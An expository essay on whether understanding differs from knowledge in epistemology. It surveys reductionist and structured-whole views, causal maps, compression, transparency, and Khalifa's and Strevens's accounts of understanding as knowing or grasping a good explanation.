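# Is Understanding Distinct from Knowledge?

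## What is at issue between knowing and understanding?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people come by it and how far it extends. Over the last few decades, many epistemologists have also studied understanding, and they disagree about whether it is distinct from knowledge. The usual example is a student who memorises facts from a textbook and can repeat each one correctly but understands very little of the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts this student with a person who is much harder to imagine, one who understands plenty yet knows hardly anything.

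The student clearly lacks something, which may just be more knowledge, in particular knowledge of why the facts on his list are true. But he could memorize those reasons too. If he still seemed not to understand, he would have to be missing something of a different kind, perhaps a grasp of how the facts relate to one another.

### The terms

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case. On the traditional account, the statement must be true, since nobody can know that the Titanic sank in 1912 if it did not. The person must also believe it and have good grounds for doing so, which rules out a lucky guess. Most philosophers add that even a well-grounded belief is not knowledge if it is true by luck. Hannon repeats a standard example in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*. Someone looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly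 twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and reasonable, but she does not know the time.

Knowing why is knowing that one thing is the case because of another. A cook who knows why his eyes are watering knows that they are watering because he is chopping onions. The thing explained (the watering eyes) depends on what explains it (the onions). Causation is the main kind of dependence but probably not the only one. If giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, its rightness depends on that obligation, though the obligation does not cause it the way onions cause tears.

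Understanding why the house burned down is an example of understanding why. Understanding a subject, such as Roman history or the presidency, is called objectual understanding. Grammar is only a rough guide to which kind a sentence describes. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, observes that "you understand why the global mean temperature has increased" can become "you understand the causes of global warming" with no real change of meaning. He therefore sorts cases by what a person understands and by what means. In understanding why, she understands an event or a fact through an explanation, while in objectual understanding she understands a topic or a system through a larger body of information, such as a whole theory.

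Some uses of "understand" fall outside the debate. Understanding a language, in the sense of knowing what its words mean, is a matter for the philosophy of language. "I understand that you are angry with me" may be a hedge or an expression of sympathy. Grimm (2009) notes in *Understanding* that, when no hedge is intended, "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" means about the same as "Mary knows that her class starts in an hour". Even Baumberger, who denies that understanding why is a kind of knowledge, accepts that understanding *that* something is so is just knowing that it is so.

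People can also understand a theory they think is false. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning things give off a special substance, but nobody can use it to understand combustion. So following an explanation is different from understanding the thing it explains, and the dispute about knowledge concerns the latter.

### Two separate questions

Philosophers often conflate two questions about understanding. The first is whether the object of understanding is a single statement or a network of connected items. The second is whether the state of mind of a person who understands is a way of knowing.

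Baumberger objects that Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin, two leading figures in the debate, compare understanding of a subject with knowledge of single statements. Such a comparison is almost bound to show a difference, but the difference may arise only because a subject covers more than a single statement. The same worry applies to the example of the memorising student. His isolated facts look poor beside an understanding of the subject, but they would also look poor beside a rich and orderly *knowledge* of it.

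One of Grimm's examples concerns the object of understanding. A woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and her cup spills, and a neighbour who sees it happen understands why. One proposal is that the neighbour's understanding amounts to knowing a single statement that correctly answers the question "Why did the coffee spill?", namely that it spilled because of the knock. This proposal is attractive because it makes the object of understanding unmysterious, but Grimm thinks it leaves too much out. To understand why the cup spilled rather than stayed upright, the neighbour must see what made the difference between those outcomes, so even in this simple case she grasps a small structure of dependence.

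His larger example is the New York subway. Paul may know a lot about the system, including its history and its routes, and still not really *know* the system, because he does not know how its parts work together. English speakers use "know" in this way for grasping a structure, so showing that understanding has a structure as its object does not yet show that it is something other than knowledge.

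Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, accepts that understanding is of networks but still calls it knowledge. On his account, the best possible understanding of a subject or phenomenon is knowledge of it that is fully comprehensive and as well connected as it can be, and lesser degrees of understanding approximate that ideal. Comprehensiveness is not enough, because someone who learned each truth about a phenomenon from a different informant and never put the pieces together would understand little. Her knowledge becomes well connected when her beliefs rest on one another in a way that reflects what she knows about which truths explain or support which others. A critic can ask whether this resting of beliefs on one another is itself knowledge or something added to it. But the position is coherent, so the claim that understanding is of networks does not by itself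 show that understanding is not knowledge.

Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, holds that the primary objects of understanding are actual causal relations in the world, not statements or sets of statements. He sees this as refining the old view that understanding is knowledge of causes.

Kvanvig accepts that understanding involves grasping a network of claims, but denies that this grasp must amount to knowledge. Alison Hills, who writes mostly about moral understanding, focuses on a single why-question and its answer, but she also denies that understanding the answer is the same as knowing it.

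Ordinary language gives some support to the view that knowing and understanding are different states. Hannon, drawing on Hills, reports that French, German, Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish all have separate expressions for knowing why and understanding why. He calls this evidence only suggestive, which seems right, because a language can have separate words for two things even when one is a kind of the other, as English does for dogs and animals.

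### What reductionism has to prove

Reductionism is the claim that understanding is nothing more than knowledge. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) wrote that philosophers of science generally took understanding to be a species of knowledge, while virtually every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about it had come to deny this. The division between the fields is less clear now, since Hannon lists a good number of epistemologists, including Grimm and Kelp, who side with the philosophers of science.

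Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends reductionism by arguing that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. In the fire example, this means that a person understands why the house burned down if and only if she knows why it burned down.

Understanding should be compared with the corresponding kind of knowledge. Suppose a climate scientist tells you that the global mean temperature has risen since the middle of the twentieth century, and you have no idea what caused the rise. You know *that* it rose but do not understand *why*. This is not a counterexample to reductionism, because reductionists pair understanding why with knowing why.

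A single person who understands why something is so without knowing why would refute the claim that understanding why requires knowing why. Such a person would fail to meet some condition on knowledge, perhaps by understanding through a false account, without believing the account, without good grounds for it, or by a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. If any of these is possible, understanding is not a species of knowledge. The person must really understand and really fail to know, and a reductionist can dispute either point. In the luck cases, Hannon thinks the claim that the person fails to know is the weaker one.

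To refute the sufficiency half, the critic needs an example of someone who knows why something happened but does not understand why. In the best-known candidate, from Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his child that faulty wiring burned down their house, but the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Morita (2024) points out in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* that a single sound counterexample is enough to refute a reduction.

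Reductionists can reply that the child merely knows too little. According to Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa later (2017) held that a person understands why something is so if and only if she has a *sufficient amount* of knowledge why. Sliwa measures the amount by the range of possibilities the person can recognise and rule out, and lets the context settle how much is enough. The child is not a counterexample to this version. The critic now has the much harder task of describing someone who has all the relevant knowledge one could ask for and still fails to understand. But the reductionist has to define "sufficient" independently, because the formula would explain very little if the word meant only "as much as it takes to understand".

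Knowledge could be necessary for understanding without being sufficient for it. For Baumberger, understanding is a *form* of knowledge if it implies knowledge, and is *identical* with knowledge only if knowledge also implies understanding. A philosopher who thinks that understanding is knowledge plus some special ability therefore accepts necessity and rejects sufficiency. Hannon uses "reductionism" for a claim weaker than identity, that understanding is a species of knowledge. Even that claim is slightly stronger than Baumberger's condition for being a form of knowledge, because a state can imply knowledge without being a kind of knowledge. Someone who regrets missing a train presumably knows that she missed it, but regret is not a kind of knowledge. So even if understanding always involves knowledge, the reductionist must still show that it involves nothing else.

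Whether understanding is a type of knowledge affects what epistemology should focus on. Hannon argues that if it is, it makes little sense to propose that understanding should replace knowledge as the field's main concern. But if understanding is distinct from knowledge and more valuable, epistemologists have long concentrated on the less valuable of the two.

### From *episteme* to the revival

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge". From the late 1970s several scholars of ancient philosophy, among them Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas, argued that "understanding" fits better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the case. Knowledge in the modern sense can be acquired easily and in isolation. A person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, while knowing nothing about why it is raining or what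 rain is. *Episteme* is neither easy to acquire nor isolated. For Plato, on Annas's reading, a person with *episteme* has a systematic understanding and not merely various truths. For Aristotle, on Jonathan Lear's, she must grasp a thing's cause or explanation. Kotsonis adds that Plato's *episteme*, which he compares to Pritchard's conception of understanding, is an achievement that cannot come from luck or from being told.

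The ancient and modern notions don't match exactly. Plato seems to have wanted a grasp that reached back to the basic elements of reality, and Aristotle a deduction from first principles, whereas today we readily say that someone understands why her coffee spilled. The history also doesn't favour one side of the modern dispute. Hannon names Aristotle as perhaps the most prominent defender of the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. *Recovering Understanding* (Zagzebski 2001) draws on Plato and Aristotle for nearly the opposite conclusion, that understanding is a state of comprehending structures that don't have the form of statements, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character. Lear's reading of Aristotle, on which to understand a thing is "to know in a deep sense what it is", is compatible with both views.

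It is uncertain why later philosophers came to concentrate on isolated statements ("I have two hands", "I am sitting in front of a fire"). Some historians point to the rise of scepticism in the Hellenistic period. Others point to the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when it became urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones.

In the philosophy of science, understanding met with suspicion. Carl Hempel, the dominant theorist of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, treated an explanation as an argument. To explain why a metal bar rusted, for example, a scientist derives a description of the rusting from the conditions (the damp air, the bar's composition) and a law connecting those conditions to rust. Hempel thought it irrelevant whether anyone then *felt* enlightened. A bad explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, can remove a person's puzzlement, and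 a good one can fail to.

Hempel was right about the feeling of understanding, and his critics mostly agreed with him there, but they objected to his identifying understanding with that feeling. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological element, belief, and few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Baumberger agrees, since a person who feels a strong "aha" on hearing that greenhouse gases warm the planet still does not understand the warming if she cannot explain how it depends on the gases. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling drives a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. A person's own report that she understands is therefore weak evidence in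 this debate, whichever side offers it.

The revival in epistemology began with Elgin, who proposed with Nelson Goodman that understanding replace knowledge as the field's central notion. Koppelberg (1993), in *Should we replace knowledge by understanding?*, replied that they had not distinguished between proposals to revise the concept of knowledge, to replace it, and to supplement it. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), Elgin argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science gives understanding through models and deliberate distortions. Linda Zagzebski came to the topic from the study of intellectual virtues, the traits of a good mind, and thought it one-sided to study knowledge while neglecting understanding and wisdom.

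DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, called Kvanvig's 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* a pioneering work. In it, Kvanvig argued that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, and that knowledge is not. He thought that, beyond truth, knowledge depends on a non-accidental connection between mind and world, whereas understanding depends on how a person combines pieces of information into a unified body.

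## What makes separate pieces of knowledge a structured whole?

Kvanvig defends a version of the structured-whole view, on which understanding consists in grasping how pieces of information fit together. Other defenders agree that knowing isolated facts, as the memorising student does, is not enough for understanding. They disagree about what sort of connection makes the facts a whole, and about whether grasping the connections is further knowledge or something other than knowledge.

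### What the connections are

For Kvanvig, understanding requires grasping "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information". Beliefs cohere when they support or explain one another. A doctor with a list of symptoms and test results begins to understand the illness when she sees that one disease would account for nearly all of them. In a later passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig distinguishes a subjective element, seeing the connections, from a more objective one. He identifies the objective element with what coherentists think justifies a belief, which is its fit with the person's other beliefs.

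Zagzebski considers a wider range of connections. Tsai (2014), in *Technê and Understanding*, quotes her as saying that a person who understands grasps how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps to a whole. The relations can be spatial, like those between places in a city, temporal, like those within a piece of music, or causal. Because she thinks these structures do not have the form of statements, she concludes that the mind must represent them in some other way, as a map or diagram does. Van Camp (2013), in *Explaining understanding (or understanding explanation)*, thinks her account fails to separate understanding from knowledge, since some knowledge may not consist of statements either.

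Zagzebski also holds that people gain understanding by mastering a *technê*, the Greek word for a practical art or skill. She says that understanding an astronomical fact requires relating it to the rest of astronomy, which takes an astronomer's skill. Tsai doubts that this distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Some philosophers hold that knowing a fact is itself an ability, such as the ability to answer questions and reason accurately about it. If they are right, ordinary knowledge arises from skill too.

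Wayne Riggs, like Kvanvig, appeals to coherence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also describes something closely related to understanding, which he calls intelligibility. It involves grasping order, pattern and connection, but it requires little accuracy. A well-constructed conspiracy theory could be intelligible in this sense.

The philosopher of science Peter Kosso looks at connections on a larger scale, between theories. Kosso (2007), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that knowing many facts does not amount to understanding without a sense of how they fit together, and that the hallmark of understanding is coherence between theories. He complains that summaries of scientific method overlook this because they concentrate on how scientists justify and verify individual claims. Kosso (2011), in *Scientific Understanding*, again argues that understanding lies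 in the connections between theories within the whole network of knowledge. On this view, a geologist with good evidence that continents move would understand their movement better once she saw how it bears on theories about the Earth's internal heat.

Van Camp's own account is the most permissive of these. He defines understanding as the recognition of connections between pieces of knowledge, and he allows connections of any kind, including logic, definition, cause, analogy and the reduction of one thing to another. In an example he takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, a person who knows nothing about radiation notices that a Geiger counter clicks near a certain rock. At first this is an isolated fact for her, but her understanding of the clicking grows as she learns that the rock is uranium, that uranium is radioactive, what radioactivity is and how the counter detects it. Van Camp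 therefore treats understanding as a quantity that increases as a person learns more about how one thing relates to the other things she knows, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for a threshold at which it starts.

On this account, as on Kelp's, understanding is a kind of knowledge, because the connections are themselves things a person knows. But the account needs to restrict which connections count. If the laboratory bought the Geiger counter on the same day as its kettle, learning this would connect the counter to something else without improving anyone's understanding of the clicks. Van Camp leaves the standards for a good framework of knowledge to science, logic and philosophy, and much of the difficulty lies in saying what those standards are.

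### Connections among beliefs and connections in the world

When a scientist uses Hempel's method to explain why a metal bar rusted, she grasps a logical connection between statements she accepts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that on this picture "all action takes place within the epistemic system", that is, among the scientist's own representations. Kim preferred a picture on which she grasps the rust's dependence on the damp air, a dependence that would hold even if nobody had any beliefs about it.

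The Stanford Encyclopedia places Kvanvig and Riggs on the side of connections among beliefs, because coherence is a relation between the contents of beliefs. Kosso's coherence between theories seems to belong there too. On the other side, philosophers have proposed that understanding involves grasping causes, laws of nature or relations of dependence more generally. Grimm and John Greco take the last view.

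The contrast matters because false beliefs can cohere. A drugged person may have rich, internally consistent delusions about what is happening around her. If coherence were sufficient, she would understand events her mind had no contact with. The Internet Encyclopedia adds another objection, that two people could then understand a subject equally well even if each denied everything the other believed about it.

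Kvanvig avoids both results by requiring the beliefs that make up understanding to be true. But this requirement also covers beliefs about what explains what. The scientist believes that the bar rusted *because of* the damp air, and that belief is true only if the rust depended on the air. Anyone who meets Kvanvig's conditions therefore has coherent beliefs and is right about what depends on what. He and Kim then disagree only about whether such a person understands the coherence or the dependence.

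Greco distinguishes the *vehicle* of understanding from its *object*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a map of Midtown Manhattan. When someone reads the map to learn how the streets are laid out, the map is the vehicle of her understanding and the streets are its object. She could study the map's colours and lettering for their own sake, but people seldom do. Similarly, a person could understand the world through a coherent set of beliefs without those beliefs being what she understands. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, combines the two sides along these lines. On his theory, a deductive argument of the right sort represents a causal process, so a person who sees why the conclusion must follow also sees how the causes produced their effect.

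In *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, Khalifa argues that coherence is only a surface feature of understanding. He finds no explicit argument for the opposite view in the literature, so he constructs one. According to this argument, other things being equal, a person who grasps more connections between a fact and other relevant facts understands better why that fact holds, and the best explanation is that understanding improves as a person's beliefs become more coherent. Khalifa accepts the point about connections but explains it differently. Scientists who know an explanation have usually considered several candidates, compared them against the evidence and come to believe the best-supported one, and anyone who does this will have a densely connected set of beliefs.

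Khalifa's example is the discovery that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, which doctors had long blamed on excess stomach acid. When the physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria in stomach samples from patients with gastritis, they asked the patients about diet, travel, drugs and contact with animals to look for other sources of infection. They also had to deal with the common belief that bacteria cannot live in stomach acid. These bacteria survive by burrowing under the stomach's mucous layer and producing enzymes that neutralise the acid. Marshall and Warren's beliefs were highly coherent, but on Khalifa's view they understood because they had tested their explanation against its rivals, and the coherence was a by-product. A coherentist can answer that ruling out rivals is one way people make their beliefs cohere. Even so, Khalifa's account more easily explains why a neat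 but untested story gives so little understanding.

### A map with six variables

An example shows what a person gains by combining facts that she already knows separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces a diagram by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues, in which six letters stand for six quantities that can vary. An arrow from one letter to another means that changes in the first bring about changes in the second. The diagram contains six arrows, which a student could learn as six separate facts:

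- Changing Z changes S.
- Changing S changes R.
- Changing S changes X.
- Changing X changes W.
- Changing Y changes X.
- Changing Y changes S.

Imagine the letters are readings on six dials of a machine. Someone sets S by hand, so that Z and Y no longer control it. What happens to the other five dials?

Changing S changes R and X, as the student can read directly from her list. It also changes W, but no item mentions S and W together, so she has to combine "changing S changes X" with "changing X changes W". Z and Y do not change, but to work this out she needs to know that her list is complete, so that no arrow runs from S back to Z or Y. No single item on the list contains that information.

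Adding simple numbers to the diagram shows more of its structure. Suppose that S equals Z plus Y unless someone sets it by hand, X equals S plus Y, R copies S, and W copies X. If Z and Y are both 1, then S and R are 2, and X and W are 3. Setting S to 5 by hand changes R to 5 and X and W to 6, while Z and Y stay at 1.

When S is no longer held fixed, raising Y from 1 to 2 raises X from 3 to 5. Half of this rise comes directly from Y, and the other half comes through S, which also rises by one. If someone holds S at 2 while Y rises, X reaches only 4. A student who relies only on "changing Y changes X" cannot tell these cases apart. If X instead equalled S *minus* Y, the two effects would cancel exactly, and raising Y would not change X unless someone held S fixed.

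The same machine illustrates Kim's contrast without any false beliefs. A student who reads 2 on dial S and 1 on dial Y can infer that Z reads 1, because S is the sum of the other two. Her inference is valid, and her beliefs are true and support one another. But she would be wrong to conclude that she could control Z by moving S, because setting S to 5 does not turn Z to 4. Given Y, she can infer either S or Z from the other, but S depends on Z and not the reverse. Someone who knew only the logical connection could not explain why the dials read as they do.

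Missing arrows matter in simple cases too. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, draws a map of the spilled coffee with places for the knee, the time of day, the music in the shop, the colour of the cup and the spill, and a single arrow from the knee to the spill. To understand why the coffee spilled, a person must distinguish the knock from the other things present, which means knowing that the music and the colour made no difference.

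Grimm calls such maps mobile because their variables can take different values. He thinks understanding requires being able to use a map to anticipate how a change in one place will spread to others, or fail to spread. Merely agreeing that the map is accurate, perhaps because an expert drew it, would not be enough. A reductionist can reply that the student who works out what happens to W has only inferred another piece of knowledge. She could in principle memorise the result of every possible change. But if Z, Y and S could each take ten values, she would need to memorise a thousand separate facts just to cover the cases in which someone sets S by hand, whereas the three short equations for R, X and W generate all of them.

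### Unification and compression

Several philosophers have thought that understanding consists in this kind of economy, or that economy is at least a good measure of it. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) trace the idea through three versions in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*.

Friedman proposed that people understand the world better as they reduce the number of brute facts, which they have to accept without explanation. Newton, for example, showed that the orbits of the planets, the tides and the fall of an apple, which had seemed unrelated, could all be derived from the same few laws. One objection is that facts can be unified in a way that no one can use. Most of chemistry may follow in principle from a few laws of quantum physics, but a chemist who knows those laws and cannot carry out the derivation is no closer to understanding why a particular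 dye is red.

Philip Kitcher argued that science increases understanding by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. An argument pattern is a form of reasoning with gaps that people fill in differently for different cases. For example, a physicist lists the forces on a body, applies the laws of motion and derives the body's path, whether the body is a planet or a cannonball. Critics object that explanations need not be arguments. For example, someone who says that the coffee spilled because a person knocked the table has explained the spill without deriving it from anything.

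Daniel Wilkenfeld, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, treats understanding as compression. To compress data is to find a short description from which a person can recover much more information, as one can recover the thousand entries from the three equations. A compressed description does not have to be an argument, and Wilkenfeld requires it to be useful to the person who has it, so his account avoids the objections to Friedman and Kitcher. Critics reply that compression concerns only past data and is no guide to new and uncertain cases. Khalifa and colleagues think the usefulness requirement answers this objection too, though they do not argue for this in detail.

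Even a useful compression may not provide understanding. Van Camp imagines a scientist who has consulted a table of 200 years of astronomical events so often that he can predict future events from its patterns. Someone could turn the table into one complicated equation that tracks the correlations. Van Camp uses the example against the view that understanding is an ability to predict, but it also counts against appeals to compression. The equation is shorter than the table and useful for forecasting, yet a person who has mastered it still has no idea why eclipses occur when they do.

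As long as nobody interferes with the dial machine, S equals Z plus Y and Z equals S minus Y. These are the same equation written two ways, so they compress the readings equally well, and both fail when someone sets S by hand. They differ only as rules about which dial responds to which. If someone turns Z by hand, S moves to the sum of Z and Y, as the first rule predicts. If someone sets S by hand, Z stays where it is, although the second rule predicts that it will move to S minus Y. A person can therefore summarise the readings very well and still be wrong about what depends on what. Defenders of compression could answer that the data should include the results of interfering with the machine, and the measure would then favour the first rule. But it would do so because the first rule captures the dependence, so compression looks more like a sign that someone has found the structure than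 like the structure itself.

### Can a person tell that she understands?

Zagzebski also argues that understanding is distinct from knowledge, starting from the idea that someone who understands sees how things are connected. It is natural to suppose that she can see only what is accessible to her mind. Knowledge requires truth, and she cannot establish by reflection alone that her beliefs are true, so she may know something without knowing that she knows it. By contrast, Zagzebski says, it is "impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", a feature she calls transparency. She adds that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

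Grimm grants that a person's understanding of concepts may be transparent, and that people who take themselves to understand something can usually point to what they think explains it. But he argues that understanding of the natural world is not transparent. In his example, you open the refrigerator and find that the light is off and the inside is warm. You see that the cord is unplugged, and you take yourself to understand why the refrigerator stopped working. But perhaps a short circuit broke it, and someone then pulled out the plug for fear of a fire. In that case you do not understand why it stopped, and you could not discover the mistake by reflection alone.

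A defender of Zagzebski might say that you still understand something of value, that refrigerators depend on electricity. Grimm answers that this is also a claim about how the world works, and reflection cannot guarantee that it is true either. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) adds historical cases from the philosopher J. D. Trout. People once thought they could see a connection between black bile and melancholy, and many have thought they saw one between their star sign and their fortunes.

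The refrigerator example assumes that nobody can understand why something happened through a false account of it. Zagzebski does not require true beliefs in every case of understanding, so she could insist that your picture of the kitchen is coherent and that you can tell it is. But that gives you only what Riggs calls intelligibility, not an understanding of why the refrigerator stopped. If understanding an event requires a correct account of it, then such understanding is no more transparent than knowledge. If it does not, it should be compared with belief, and a person can often tell by reflection what she believes, too.

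Pritchard accepts that understanding requires truth, but he thinks a person who understands must also have grounds she can find by reflection. Knowledge does not always require this. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can be very reliable without being able to say how they do it, and many philosophers accept that they know which chicks are male. It sounds much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can explain nothing about it.

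Grimm replies that young children and animals seem to grasp what depends on what long before they can put it into words, if they ever can. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, infants between seven and ten months old watched a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if nobody was there, as though they had assumed that someone had thrown the bag. New Caledonian crows behaved more warily when a stick moved with nobody there to move it. Gopnik found that children of two or three could work out whether a block's shape, colour or size made a machine play music.

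These results do not settle the matter, because a long look may show only that an infant did not expect what she saw. The children who worked out how to start the machine are better evidence, since they had to identify which feature made a difference. Grimm allows that philosophers could reserve a term such as "reflective understanding" for people who can state their reasons. But Ernest Sosa already draws the same line between animal and reflective knowledge, so the ability to state one's reasons would not distinguish understanding from knowledge.

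## What does it mean to say that understanding is knowing a good explanation?

Many philosophers of science would say that the person in front of the warm refrigerator lacks only knowledge of what broke it. On their view, to understand why it stopped working is to know a good explanation of why it stopped. Khalifa (2018), in *What do you understand?*, calls this the received view. Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, argues against it and reports that others call it the "Standard Story". If it is right, a theory of understanding consists mostly of a theory of explanation, plus an account of what counts as knowing a good explanation.

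### Knowledge of causes

Philosophers who held this view seldom argued for it. Grimm lists Wesley Salmon, James Woodward and Philip Kitcher among those who assume that understanding is a kind of knowledge. He also quotes Peter Achinstein, who defined explaining something as saying something in order to make it understandable, and took the resulting understanding to be "a form of knowledge". Because Achinstein defined explanation in terms of understanding, he could not also define understanding as knowledge of an explanation without circularity. Most defenders of the received view instead define understanding in terms of explanation.

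Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what an explanation is. For Salmon, explaining an event usually means exposing the hidden mechanism that produced it. In 1976, a number of people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at nearly the same time, and nobody could explain the outbreak satisfactorily until researchers identified the bacterium responsible and found its source. On Salmon's account, people came to understand the outbreak by acquiring this knowledge. He also accepted that understanding grows when people organise what they know under fewer assumptions, as Friedman had proposed, or learn a missing fact that answers a why-question. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Knowing such an explanation means being able to answer what-if questions, such as whether anyone would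 have fallen ill without the bacterium.

In a passage that Grimm quotes, Peter Lipton sums up the view by saying that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". It is *more* knowledge because a person can know that something happened without knowing what caused it.

In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton compares five ideas of what an explanation gives us to argue that understanding is knowing a good explanation. An explanation might give us a reason to believe an event happened, make the event familiar, fit it into a unified pattern, show that it had to happen, or tell us about its causes. He tests each idea against three facts about explanation.

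The first fact is that you can know that something is so without understanding why. This counts against the idea that explanations work by giving reasons for belief, since an expert's testimony can give you an excellent reason to believe that something happened without explaining why it did.

Lipton's second fact is that an explanation can help us understand something even if nobody has explained the explanation itself. The same side of the moon always faces the Earth because the moon takes as long to spin once as it does to orbit the Earth once. This explains what we see even if we cannot say why the two periods match.

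Lastly, the thing explained can be part of the evidence for its own explanation. A galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light shifts towards the red, and that shift may be astronomers' reason to believe the galaxy is moving away. If explaining something meant giving a reason to believe it, this would be a vicious circle.

Knowledge of causes passes all three tests. We can know that something happened without knowing its cause, know its cause without knowing what caused the cause itself, and discover a cause from its effect. Of the other accounts, only unification comes close, and Lipton is unsure whether it passes the second test.

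He also lists difficulties for his own view. Some explanations do not cite causes. If someone throws a bundle of sticks spinning into the air and we freeze the scene, more of the sticks will be near the horizontal than near the vertical. The explanation is geometric, since there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. Also, most causes do not explain. The Big Bang is one of the causes of a student's late essay, but citing it will not satisfy his teacher. So the received view needs a standard for picking out the causes that matter, and the word "good" partly refers to that standard.

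### Four versions of the view

According to Newman, the epistemologists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that to understand why something is the case is to know propositions that state an explanation of it. Taken literally, this requires too little. In the earlier example of the metal bar that rusted in damp air, a person could know that the air was damp and that the bar rusted without connecting the two. She would know the statements that make up an explanation, but not that one explains the other. More careful versions of the view address this connection.

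In 2011 Khalifa proposed an analysis with four conditions. Let p be the thing explained, for example that the bar rusted. A person understands why p if and only if

1. she knows that p;
2. for some statement q, she knows that q is the best available explanation of p;
3. she can correctly explain p with q; and
4. she can identify the features that make q the best explanation.

The first two conditions require only true beliefs that are not due to epistemic luck, but Khalifa takes such beliefs to be knowledge. He concludes that understanding why p reduces to knowing that p and knowing that q is the best available explanation of p.

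Khalifa (2012), in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?*, uses a simpler list of three items of knowledge. The person knows that what does the explaining is true, that the thing explained is true, and, of some link between them, that it is the correct explanatory link. Khalifa offered this list as a foil to rival theories and was agnostic about whether it accurately described understanding. His *EMU Defended* gives a first approximation, that a person understands why p if and only if there is some q such that she knows that q explains p.

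The most important part of knowing an explanation is knowing the link between the explanation and what it explains. On a causal theory of explanation the link is causal, and on Hempel's it is a derivation from laws. People can know more or less about the same link. One person may know only that the damp air made the bar rust, while another may know that moisture from the air formed a film of water on the metal and that iron reacts with oxygen where it is wet. Khalifa holds that the second person understands better because they know a deeper description of the link. Newman objects that following such a link is a skill, not a further item of knowledge.

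In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that to understand a phenomenon scientifically is to *grasp* a correct scientific explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of statements with a certain structure, such as a deductive argument or a description of a causal process. To grasp an explanation, a person must grasp both that things are as the statements describe and that the statements have the structure an explanation needs.

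Strevens thinks grasping takes more than knowing. Someone who knows little chemistry can know that water is H2O, even though "H2O" is just a label to her for some molecule or other. Similarly, a person might know Newton's laws and have been told by a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. Strevens says she does not understand Kepler's laws if she can't see how they follow. He does not try to say what grasping is, and calls its nature perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. But he allows that it may be a special kind of knowledge, so his view is closer to Khalifa's than it first appears.

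*Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (Khalifa 2017) gives the most developed version of this view, replacing the all-or-nothing formulas with degrees of understanding. An atmospheric physicist and a first-year student may both understand why the sky is blue, but the physicist understands it better. Kelp also recognises degrees, but he starts from ideal understanding and works down, whereas Khalifa starts from minimal understanding and a way of comparing how well people understand.

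For minimal understanding of why p, a person must believe that q explains why p, and it must be at least approximately true that it does. She need not *know* it. Above this minimum, one person understands why p better than another if and only if at least one of two things holds, other things being equal:

- *The Nexus Principle:* she grasps the explanatory nexus of p more completely. The nexus consists of all the correct explanations of p together with the relations between them.
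- *The Scientific Knowledge Principle:* her grasp of the nexus is more like scientific knowledge of it.

Each principle depends on a further definition. In the first principle, an explanation is correct if it meets four conditions. The thing explained must be at least approximately true, and what explains it must make a difference to it. The explanation must also meet any reasonable requirement about what exists. Khalifa leaves this condition open because philosophers disagree about whether statements about unobservable things, such as electrons, must be true to explain anything. Finally, the explanation must meet the standards of the particular field and question.

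According to the second principle, a person has scientific knowledge of an explanation if the way she evaluated it makes her belief in it safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how she formed it. She evaluates an explanation by comparing it with its rivals, as Marshall and Warren did for ulcers. Khalifa and colleagues add that she should use the best available methods and evidence, and normally end up believing only the clear winners.

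Khalifa then defines ideal understanding as understanding that is logically impossible to surpass. We can correctly say that someone "understands why" if she has at least minimal understanding and comes close enough to the ideal for the situation. For example, Khalifa knows little more about why his car moves than that he presses the pedal. This counts as understanding when he is driving around Vermont, but it wouldn't in a repair shop.

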